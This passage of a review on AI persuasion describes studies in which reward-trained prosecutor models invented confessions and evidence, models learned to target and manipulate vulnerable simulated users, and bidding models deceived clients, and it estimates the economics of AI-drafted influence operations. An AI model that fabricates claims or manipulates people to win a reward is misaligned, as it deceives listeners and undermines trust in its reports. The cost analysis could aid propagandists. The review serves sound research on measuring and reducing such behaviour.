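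Few real corrections work under such favourable conditions. Everyone received this one immediately after reading the exact claims it addressed. People who come across a false story online may never see a correction, or may see one for a different version. A paltering text would also leave a corrector with fewer false statements to rebut.

Disinformation campaigns usually depend on people passing the message on as well as believing it. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted a post as shared if the rating was above 50.

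When the models argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting a theory had much less effect. Support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. Gemini produced no clear change. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories, support fell by 20.8 points.

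People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible, because sharing a false story can damage their reputation and half-believing one does not. The experiment measured only intentions, since no one published these posts. Still, a deceiver who changes minds with invented evidence may struggle to get people to repeat it.

### When true facts are scarce

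The two fabrication tests differ greatly in strength. The instruction to fabricate increased the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, while the truth constraint reduced the share of false ones by about 17. (The thresholds also differ slightly, since Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as inaccurate if it scored 50 or less, and Costello and colleagues counted it as false below 40.)

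A rough calculation suggests that strength is not the only difference. With about 12 claims per conversation, the truth constraint removed roughly two false claims in favour of a theory. If this caused the whole loss of 4.3 points, each false claim added about two points more than the true one that replaced it. The British experiment seems to rule out an advantage that large, because its upper limit was 0.56 points, assuming 20 claims. So the constraint probably weakened the arguments in other ways too, and false claims probably add more when the subject is a conspiracy theory.

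The second possibility makes sense if invention matters most where true supporting facts are scarce, though this is an inference that neither study tested. A model arguing about housing policy can replace an invented statistic with a real one that supports the point about as well. A model arguing for a false conspiracy theory can find true facts about the people and places involved, but no true evidence that the conspiracy happened, so without invention it has to rely on suggestion. This would also explain why the truth constraint did so little harm to arguments against the theories, which had plenty of true facts to draw on.

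Elections are a less extreme case. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) published a companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election, and also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, even though participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

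Lin and colleagues found that models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'".

That is compatible with the idea of scarcity if scarcity means how few true facts a model can recall, rather than how few exist. A model that can recall fewer accurate points in a candidate's favour will run out sooner and may fill the gap with errors. Alternatively, the training text might contain more false claims in favour of some candidates, which the models then repeat.

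To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many true facts were available to each side, and none of these studies measured that. Costello and colleagues did find that people's belief in some theories was easier to influence than their belief in others. The gap in belief between people who heard a theory promoted and people who heard it attacked was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 points for an alleged cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. It is unknown whether the supply of true facts has anything to do with that difference.

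## Does training a model to persuade make it fabricate more?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade sometimes lowered its accuracy. But fabrications are hard to count on an open political question, because nobody can list every fact a model might fairly use. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by using criminal trials, where the evidence is a fixed list.

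### Prosecuting old cases

The researchers used 1,221 cases tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. An earlier paper, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), had turned these records into a persuasion game. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a summary of the case and a numbered list of evidence. Another plays the juror and sees the summary but not the list. The prosecutor argues for conviction in three rounds, and after each round, the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

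The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and the juror was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A "neutral" juror started at 50%, while a "stubborn" one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutors were then trained with reinforcement learning on 1,121 of the cases. Their reward was the rise in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, so the reward didn't depend on whether the arguments were true. No prompt asked the prosecutor to make anything up, and the basic prompt told it to be honest about what it presented.

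A claim counted as fabricated if it added a specific, checkable fact, such as a witness, a document or a date, that appeared in neither the summary nor the evidence. Distorting real evidence counted separately, as misrepresentation.

### From one fabrication to six

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) had already shown that reinforcement learning can make small models more persuasive, and it did so here too. On the 100 test cases, training raised Qwen3-4B's average effect on the stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.37 to 0.86. The juror started out 10% sure of guilt, so the largest possible effect was 0.90. The trained prosecutors left it about 96% sure on average.

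During the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, about the theft of a sailor's clothes, the juror stood at 45% after the first round and noted the lack of an eyewitness or confession. In the second round, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, since no trial in the collection took place after 1913.

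Prosecutors trained against the neutral juror fabricated something in 73% of games, compared with nearly 100% for those trained against the stubborn one. This fits the idea that fabrication matters most when true supporting facts are scarce. The stubborn juror required decisive proof, and if the list contained none, the prosecutor could supply it only by making it up.

After training, both prosecutors also made substantially more fabricated claims in two tasks that were not part of the training, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The nutrition task is a limited test because its 28 versions all use the same five facts.

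The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its judgments about misaligned strategies, a category that covers fabrication, misrepresentation and coercion. But they checked only 30 games, and none came from models trained on the persuasion reward alone, which fabricated the most.

### Does fabrication earn the reward?

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which strategies were associated with success. They checked each game for 42 strategies, 31 of them acceptable and 11 misaligned.

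A simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief could mislead. Suppose the juror usually ends at 90% in a strong case and 30% in a weak one. If the prosecutor fabricates mainly in the weak case, fabrication will appear to lower belief, even if it raised the result from 30% to 40%. The researchers therefore removed the average differences between cases, and between combinations of model and prompt, from both the final belief and the record of strategy use, then correlated what was left. In the example, the fabricated argument would count as ten points better than usual for its case.

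Fabrication, misrepresentation and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what probability to hold) were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Their use also increased the most in training. But some honest strategies, including logical argument, also correlated with larger shifts.

These correlations don't prove that fabrication caused the gains. Prosecutors often combine strategies, so a game with an invented witness may also contain a better argument. If a prosecutor invents evidence because the juror's replies show it is losing, as in the case of the stolen clothes, the correlation could understate the effect of fabrication. A direct test would have the same prosecutor argue the same case twice, once with an invented item and once without.

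Training rewarded any strategy that swayed the juror, honest or not, which partly explains the result. It could reinforce whichever strategies the model found first, and inventing a confession may be easier for a small model than building a strong case from circumstantial evidence.

### Lies or hallucinations?

The invented evidence could be lies or hallucinations. Wei and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by asking the models about their own fabricated claims.

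The researchers collected three sets of 100 fabricated claims from each model, one before training, one halfway through and one at the end. Each version of the model then assessed all three sets in two ways. In the direct test, it saw the case and the evidence and said whether the claim was true. In the other test, it resumed its role as prosecutor, and the conversation was replayed to just before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted to ask whether the claim was true and required a truthful answer for the record.

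The models rejected some of the claims and accepted others, so the fabrications appear to include both lies and hallucinations. Trained versions accepted more of the same false claims than untrained ones. But fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. Both models made more mistakes as prosecutor than in the direct test.

The researchers suggest that the pressure of the role increases hallucination. But a model acting as prosecutor that accepts a false claim may be continuing to lie, since admitting the truth would damage its case. The direct test is better evidence because it removes that incentive. However, the error rate in that test covers only false claims, so a trained model might do worse because it has become more likely to call any statement true.

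### What reduced it

Wei and colleagues first added a list of permitted and forbidden strategies to the prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Also training the models on examples of honest prosecution reduced the number by 16–45%. When reinforcement learning then rewarded only persuasion, the models quickly went back to the forbidden strategies, although those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples remained somewhat better. In one game, Qwen3-4B listed "no false claims" among its rules in its written reasoning, then relied on an invented letter in its argument.

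Changing the reward worked better. The researchers deducted 0.3 points for each kind of misaligned strategy in a game, so using one paid off only if it raised the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points. These are the changes after 200 steps of training, with the list of strategies in the prompt:

| Model and starting point | Misaligned strategies per game | Effect on the juror |
|---|---|---|
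| Qwen3-4B, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

With the penalty, the models still became more persuasive, but by much less than before. Without it, the basic prompt and 100 steps had brought gains of about 76% and 132%. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini, both small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

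The table probably overstates the reduction in fabrication. Most of the improvement came from less coercion, while fabrication and other distortions proved harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty applied once per kind of strategy, so a prosecutor that had already invented one fact could invent five more without further penalty.

Teaching the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably reduce their use of misaligned strategies. After extra training on true and false claims, they identified false ones almost perfectly but used about as many of these strategies as before. The penalty reduced the strategies without making the models much better at spotting fabrications. A reward for persuasion alone does not discourage a model from using claims it can recognise as false.

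A penalty can also target the effect on the listener. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who created the house and nutrition tasks, measured how far a conversation moved the listener's beliefs from the truth. This measure can detect paltering as well as fabrication. When they trained a small Llama model to minimize it in the house task, the model scored 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the standard chat version's 0.49. They report no significant sacrifice in performance, but the average task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

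### Sales, votes and engagement

Other experiments with competitive rewards show smaller and less consistent effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winners. One version of the training also taught them to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the share of messages that an automated check flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks):

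| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. In the last row, disinformation fell while the posts became more popular. The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used demographic profiles instead of short biographies, the average change in election disinformation was zero.

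In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models negotiate prices and found that rewarding Qwen3-8B for profit made it a stronger negotiator but less honest. But dishonesty did not guarantee a good deal. Among five models without this training, those that knew the other side's price limit often misled that side about their own, yet usually got the smaller share of the gains.

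*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that competed for contracts and then revised their own written strategies. When GPT-5 was given permission to deceive, the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%, but its success rate rose only from 6% to 8%. When a Qwen model revised its strategy after seeing the results, its success rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it also deceived more. Because deceiving more barely helped GPT-5, Qwen's revision may have helped mainly by making the deception, or the rest of the bid, better suited to the client.

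Rewards based on user approval can produce deception that is harder to find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated users' ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately. A test that measured only average behaviour could easily miss this.

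### A juror that trusts the evidence

The main limitation of the Old Bailey experiment is that the juror is a language model. It was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented confession could carry as much weight as a real one, and there was no defence lawyer to challenge it. Human jurors would probably have questioned the surveillance video.

The researchers got similar results when they tested the models on a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but two language models may share the same weaknesses. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of persuasive arguments with the arguments' effects on people and finds only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion. Training against a model audience could therefore reward invented experts and documents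 more than training against a human audience would. In simulated sales conversations, Huan and colleagues found that more honest salespeople got worse scores, but the judge was again a model, and it had no access to the product's true specifications.

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. Participants preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training had raised this model's rate of misrepresentation only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims can explain very little of its advantage.

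A trial with real customers suggests the opposite of the Old Bailey results. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with Javo, a model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites. Visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead. Yet auditors found unsupported claims in only 0.15% of Javo's turns, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2. Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it, among other things, not to make claims that weren't in the shop's catalogue. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher in simulated sales but much lower on a test of following shop policy. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review, so someone else needs to replicate the result.

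## Is the tendency to invent useful for creative writing?

Writing fiction and hallucinating both involve making things up, so training a model to stop inventing facts might also make its fiction duller. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" in programs that generate text from probabilities.

Researchers measure several aspects of creativity separately. Divergent thinking means producing many varied ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick. Convergent thinking means finding the one answer that fits, as in a riddle. Narrative quality is how good a story is, including whether it is coherent and complete. A list of bizarre uses for a brick can score highly for divergent thinking but be useless for writing a novel.

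### Why the two might share a source

The main argument is that raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, produces both more variety and more errors. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a 90% probability and a wrong answer 10%. At a temperature of 2, these become 75% and 25%. If the model is instead naming a heroine, and gives a common name 90% and a rare one 10%, the rare name also rises to 25%.

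But users can set a high temperature for fiction and a low one for answering questions. Extra randomness also doesn't reliably improve stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes three ways of getting less predictable stories from the same model. Two of them worked, but each produced at least one broken story. In a blind reading of four pairs, the two raters found the ordinary story better and more creative every time, though four pairs is a tiny sample.

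There is some evidence that hallucination is linked to loose association in models' reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) looked at models that reason about images, and separated normal reasoning steps from divergent ones, which make looser associations. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the divergent steps. Loose association is evidently a poor way to work out what is in a picture, but a story doesn't have to match an existing picture.

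Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, looked for a link in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They found the weights that mattered for instructions such as "Surprise me" but not for ones such as "Be precise", and strengthened them in six small and medium-sized models. In ratings by 720 people, the altered models' suggested uses for everyday objects were more original and surprising but less practical. The models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by an average of 3.13 percentage points. When the researchers left out weights that mattered for MMLU, accuracy fell by another 0.71 points.

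Schapiro and colleagues conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are entangled in the weights, but they acknowledge that their method of ranking weights may have produced this result. A lower MMLU score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model invents more, because the test doesn't distinguish a guess from an admission of ignorance.

### Hallucinations that resemble stories

In *Confabulation*, an earlier defence of hallucination, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that models fill gaps with plausible details much as people do when they turn scattered information into a story. To test this, they took three collections of dialogue in which each reply had a label such as "hallucinated" or "truthful". A classifier trained on Reddit posts scored each reply from 0 to 1 for narrativity, or how much it resembled a story.

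| Dataset | Replies | Hallucinated, average score | Truthful, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 21,445 | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 2,397 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies were more story-like in all three. In a statistical model of all 43,842 replies, the chance that a reply was at least partly hallucinated rose from about 59% at a narrativity of 0 to 73% at a narrativity of 1.

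More story-like replies also scored higher on an automated measure of coherence, but narrativity explained only about 0.4% of the variation in coherence scores. This test examined how coherence related to narrativity, so it doesn't directly show that hallucinated replies were more coherent than truthful ones.

None of this shows that hallucination makes for better fiction. People, not models, wrote the FaithDial replies, and the "truthful" group included generic and uncooperative replies, which leave little room for a story. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the gap was only about a tenth of the typical spread in scores. The cutoff for the most story-like quarter of replies there was slightly higher for truthful replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759).

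Storytelling could also lead to hallucination, because a story needs names, places and events, and each one is another chance to say something unsupported. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in political persuasion, where models that made more claims also made a larger share of false ones. The classifier also identifies stories but doesn't measure their quality. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that narrativity causes coherence, and they call for tests with human readers.

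### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

A better test is to reduce hallucination and see how creativity changes. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) did this with three existing methods, all of which they expected to make models less creative.

- **Chain of Verification (CoVe)** has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them, and then revise.
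- **Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa)** compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer, and favours tokens that gained support in between. Suppose the early layer gives Sydney 40% and Canberra 5% as the capital of Australia, and the final layer gives them 45% and 40%. Sydney is still ahead, but Canberra's probability has grown eightfold, so DoLa favours Canberra.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** searches a collection of documents and adds the three most relevant passages to the prompt.

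The researchers tested five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on NeoCoder, a set of 199 programming problems, each with up to five restrictions on technique. The convergent score is the share of programs that work and obey the restrictions. The divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions to the same problem.

The researchers also tested three of the models on CS4, in which a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. Here the convergent score is a coherence rating multiplied by the share of requirements met. The divergent score depends on how many of the story's two-, three- and four-word sequences are distinct. The researchers didn't use RAG for the stories because there are no obvious documents to retrieve for an imaginary plot.

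These are the approximate changes in the divergent scores, relative to the same models without the method:

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for the smallest Llama, +2% to +4% for two other models, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for two Llama models, +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly between −0.5% and −2.5% | Down to −8% for the smallest Llama, −2% to −3% for the others |
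| RAG | Between −5% and +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Convergent scores barely changed with any method. If hallucination and creativity came from a single tendency, all three methods should have lowered the divergent scores, but CoVe usually raised them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's verification questions stop a model from settling too soon on its first idea, although they didn't isolate the cause.

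To study DoLa further, the researchers trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether it would write an unusual program. The early layers, which DoLa subtracts, tended to predict this better. When the researchers amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent scores did not fall. DoLa may therefore reduce creativity because of which layers it subtracts, rather than because it makes models more factual.

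The experiment reports no hallucination scores, so it doesn't show how much each method reduced false statements in these models. The divergent scores are also weak evidence of good writing. A program can earn credit for new techniques even if it doesn't run, and a random string of words would get close to full marks for distinct phrases. Few readers would notice a 2% change on such a measure.

### Inventing scientific hypotheses

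Scientific ideas are a harder test, because a good hypothesis has to be both new and compatible with known facts. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 open-ended problems in ten fields. They called an answer an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for originality and for value, and at least 3 for feasibility. They called it "defective" if it contained factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles.

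A looser prompt that encouraged innovation raised the share of intelligent hallucinations in all six models and lowered the share of defective ones. For GPT-4o, intelligent hallucinations rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and defective ones fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. Retrieval lowered both in every model, and so did a lower temperature in the five models where it could be adjusted. So here too, whether reducing defective hallucinations also reduces intelligent ones depends on the method.

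"Intelligent hallucination" is a misleading name, though. The scoring rule doesn't require a false statement, so the label could apply to any original, valuable and feasible proposal. If a model produces more of these, its ideas are better according to the judges, which were mostly language models, but it may not have hallucinated.

In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) compared ways of generating hypotheses about desalination and parliamentary deadlock. When a model answered directly, about 41% of its hypotheses were specific, feasible, logically possible and distinct from one another. When it reviewed its own work, about 66% were. A more elaborate system with a critic and web search reached only 44%, though its ideas were slightly more original.

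This agrees with the CoVe result, where review also helped. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that speculation is valuable only when something constrains and checks it. The study is small, with 180 runs on two problems, and a language model judged feasibility. The author, an upper-secondary student, notes that the methods with more steps used more computation, which may explain part of their advantage.

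### Fiction is invention on request

Unlike a factual question, a request for a story about an imaginary town involves no missing fact for the model to guess. A model can hallucinate less because it knows more or because it abstains more often, and neither prevents it from inventing a town when a user wants one. So a model that rarely hallucinates could, in principle, write excellent fiction.

Rankings based on people's votes give this only indirect support. On the website Arena (2026), people vote for the better of two models' answers. In its overall text ranking on 20 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a rating of 1,529, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth with 1,515. By the usual formula for such ratings, Fable's 14-point lead over Carbon means it should win about 52% of their direct comparisons. According to Artificial Analysis, the two Gemini models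 have the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, so a model can rarely hallucinate and still be popular.

That ranking covers everyday chat, though, so it doesn't measure how well the Gemini models write fiction. Fable also led Arena's separate creative writing ranking two days later, by four points, but one model's position can't show whether a tendency to hallucinate helps or hurts creative writing. Votes reflect what people like on a quick reading, which may not be what makes a good novel.

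*CREATE* (2026) tested creativity in a task where accuracy matters, asking models to produce varied chains of associations built from factual statements. The strongest models could evidently be creative without relying on errors, despite an apparent trade-off in which GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less creative. Sonnet had the highest creative score when every valid chain counted. When only entirely factual chains counted, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 were the two best, and the open models fell far behind.

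Writing in character may affect how a model internally represents truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured internal signs of truth while models played people with historical worldviews. Those signs shifted only partially towards the character's beliefs. Inventing on request and making an error therefore seem to be distinct inside a model, though perhaps not completely separate.

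Accuracy can also help a novelist directly. A historical novel may need to set an invented murder on real streets, and any long story has to stay consistent with itself. If a character is an only child in chapter one and has a sister in chapter five, the model has contradicted the text it was supposed to follow, which is the same kind of mistake it makes in a bad summary.

When a newer model does write dull stories, the cause may lie elsewhere. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) links post-training to a loss of variety in themes, emotion and style. It cites a finding by West and Potts that base models beat post-trained ones at tasks that need unpredictable output, including creative writing. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who trace the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to data on people's preferences. If raters favour familiar text, training on their choices could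 make fiction predictable without making the model more truthful.

### An invented story meant to deceive

Someone who wants a false story to pass off as true is also asking the model to invent. This falsehood is requested, and it depends on the model's skill at fiction and its willingness to comply. Costello and colleagues' truth constraint removed most of GPT-4o's false claims, which shows how much instructions can affect what a model invents. A model that hallucinated less could presumably still supply most of what such a user wanted.

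The creativity tests also reward qualities that a deceiver may not need. A false news report has to look ordinary, so originality or surprise could make it less believable. Narrative skill may matter more than originality. Sui and colleagues cite research in which compelling stories persuaded people better than structured arguments, especially about health, but they didn't test whether hallucinated text has that effect.

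None of these creativity experiments involved a user who intended to deceive or measured whether readers mistook an invented story for fact. The claim that hallucination is separate from skill at deceptive storytelling is therefore an inference from ordinary fiction and from experiments on persuasion.

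## When does invention help people who set out to deceive, and when does it cost them?

An unplanned error hurts a deceiver only if someone notices it and then doubts the rest of the message. How likely that is depends on the deceiver's goal, so some deceptions still work after thousands of errors while others fail after one.

### How much accuracy a deception needs

Flooding a platform with posts needs the least accuracy. The aim may be to make an opinion look common or to distract from something else, and no single post has to survive a check. If one post in a hundred contains an absurd mistake, the campaign loses about 1% of its posts, because readers have no obvious reason to connect that post with the others.

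A credible false institution, such as an invented think tank, needs much more. Its publications share a name, so a reader who finds one invented source may distrust all of them. Suppose the institution publishes 60 articles, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that would expose the fraud to a careful reader. The chance that at least one article contains such an error is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. It would be about 95% if the chance per article were 5%, and about 6% if it were 0.1%. This assumes that errors are independent and that somebody reads every article carefully, which is probably more scrutiny than the articles would get.

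Deception leaves the least room for error when the target is one informed person, such as an editor or an official, who knows the subject and can ask questions. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that didn't depend on AI. Russia's military intelligence agency ran a news site about Syria under the names of invented journalists, and sympathetic publications reprinted their articles. Then the "journalists" began to plagiarize each other. An editor who had received one of the articles asked about it, got an odd reply, and started to investigate the site. A quotation invented by a language model could have prompted the same question.

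A model's inventions can also mislead the person using it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model's fabricated results had hampered an intruder who was using it to attack computer systems.

### Deceiving people with true material

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions of a target audience. Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford studied how language models might change such operations and assessed ways to limit the damage, including making models more sensitive to facts. They expected this to reduce blatant falsehoods but leave much of the problem, because most successful operations include or build on claims with a kernel of truth. They cite Kate Starbird and two co-authors, who argue that effective disinformation needs a core of plausible, verifiable information, which its creators then reshape with half-truths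 and exaggerations.

A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help people deceive. It could write slanted text, draw attention to one scandal and away from another, or leave out the innocent explanation for a suspicious fact. It could also write claims that nobody can disprove, such as "people here no longer trust the council", or write accurate text for someone who is lying about who they are.

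Goldstein and colleagues suggest that, when used by skilled people, a model that stayed close to the truth might be more persuasive than one that often produced falsehoods. They did not test this experimentally, and later results support it only in part. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones on ordinary political issues, but GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues constrained it to true claims.

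Goldstein and colleagues mention methods for making models more sensitive to facts, such as web search and rewards for correct answers. These methods mainly reduce errors in ordinary use and don't prevent a model from writing falsehoods on request. If developers train a model to refuse such requests, a propagandist can switch to a model without that training.

A deceptive campaign may need little outright falsehood, as a case from June 2026 shows. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, one group generated posts claiming that demand from AI data centers was raising American electricity prices. SlashGear calls this disinformation, but many Americans sincerely believe the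 claim, and how true it is remains debatable. The clearest deception was about who was behind the posts. Because OpenAI depends on data centers, its evidence about the accounts deserves more weight than any view it implies about electricity prices.

### The price of an unusable draft

Hallucination can cost a deceiver money even if no reader ever sees the error, because somebody has to find it and discard the draft. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, provides a way to estimate this. Musser compares an operation in which people write short social media posts with one in which a model drafts them and a person reviews each draft. The model is cheaper if

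(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

where

- w is the hourly wage
- L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- α (alpha) is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post
- IC is the cost of running the model to produce one draft
- p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

The right side is the cost of a post written by a person. On the left, w/(αL) is the labour cost of reviewing one draft, and adding IC gives the full cost of that draft. Dividing by p adds the cost of the drafts the operation discards.

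In the middle of Musser's range for each term, a person earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs about 36.5 cents. Reviewing is six times as fast, so the same person can review 90 drafts an hour, at 6.1 cents each. Running the model adds about one cent, for a total of 7.1 cents per draft. The model breaks even when about 19% of its drafts are usable (7.1/36.5). Below that share, it is cheaper to have people write the posts.

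| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost of one usable post |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71 cents |
| 19% | About 37 cents, the same as a person |
| 50% | 14 cents |
| 75% | 9 cents |
| 95% | 7 cents |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got an average break-even share of 25%, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%. The average is higher than 19% mainly because slow reviewing raises the break-even share more than fast reviewing lowers it. With the other terms unchanged, the share is about 53% if reviewing is twice as fast as writing, and 13% if it is ten times as fast.

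These estimates are rough because the wages and output come from a few news reports and job advertisements, almost all about Russian operations, and the review speeds come mostly from studies of programmers. The general result is more reliable, because running a model costs so little that the condition is close to α > 1/p. If one draft in five is usable, a person must be able to review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

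### How fewer errors could make misuse cheaper

Suppose that half of a model's drafts are usable, a quarter fail because they contain a wrong name or date, and a quarter fail for other reasons. If the developer eliminates the factual errors, the usable share rises from 50% to 75%, and the cost of a usable post falls by a third, from 14 cents to about 9. Propagandists benefit from this saving even if the developer made the change to help students and doctors.

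Accuracy could matter even more because it affects how long review takes. A reviewer may only glance at the tone of each comment in a flood of short ones, but might have to look up every reference in a false institution's report. If that takes as long as writing the report, α is 1 and the break-even share is above 100%, so the model can never be cheaper. A model whose references are nearly always real might let the reviewer skip most of the checks, which would sharply lower the break-even share. This goes beyond Musser's calculation, which covers short posts, and Musser warns that a model could be good enough for those but not for long articles.

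Some ways of reducing hallucination would not help a deceiver in this way. If a model replaces an invented date with "I don't know", the draft becomes more usable only if the text works without the date. Refusals lower the usable share directly. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to in only 21% of conversations. If the rates were the same for posts, GPT-5.2 would be close to the break-even point, while Claude Opus 4.6, at 97%, would be far above it. But Musser finds that such obstacles hinder a propagandist much less when they can use an open model that performs nearly as well.

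Writing is also only part of what an operation pays for. Musser estimates that a campaign of ten million posts could save about $3 million if 75% of the drafts were usable (95% range: $430,000 to $9.4 million). But maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the text. In 2024, KQED reported Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem, distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a Russia-linked content farm that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, the campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI-generated content alone.

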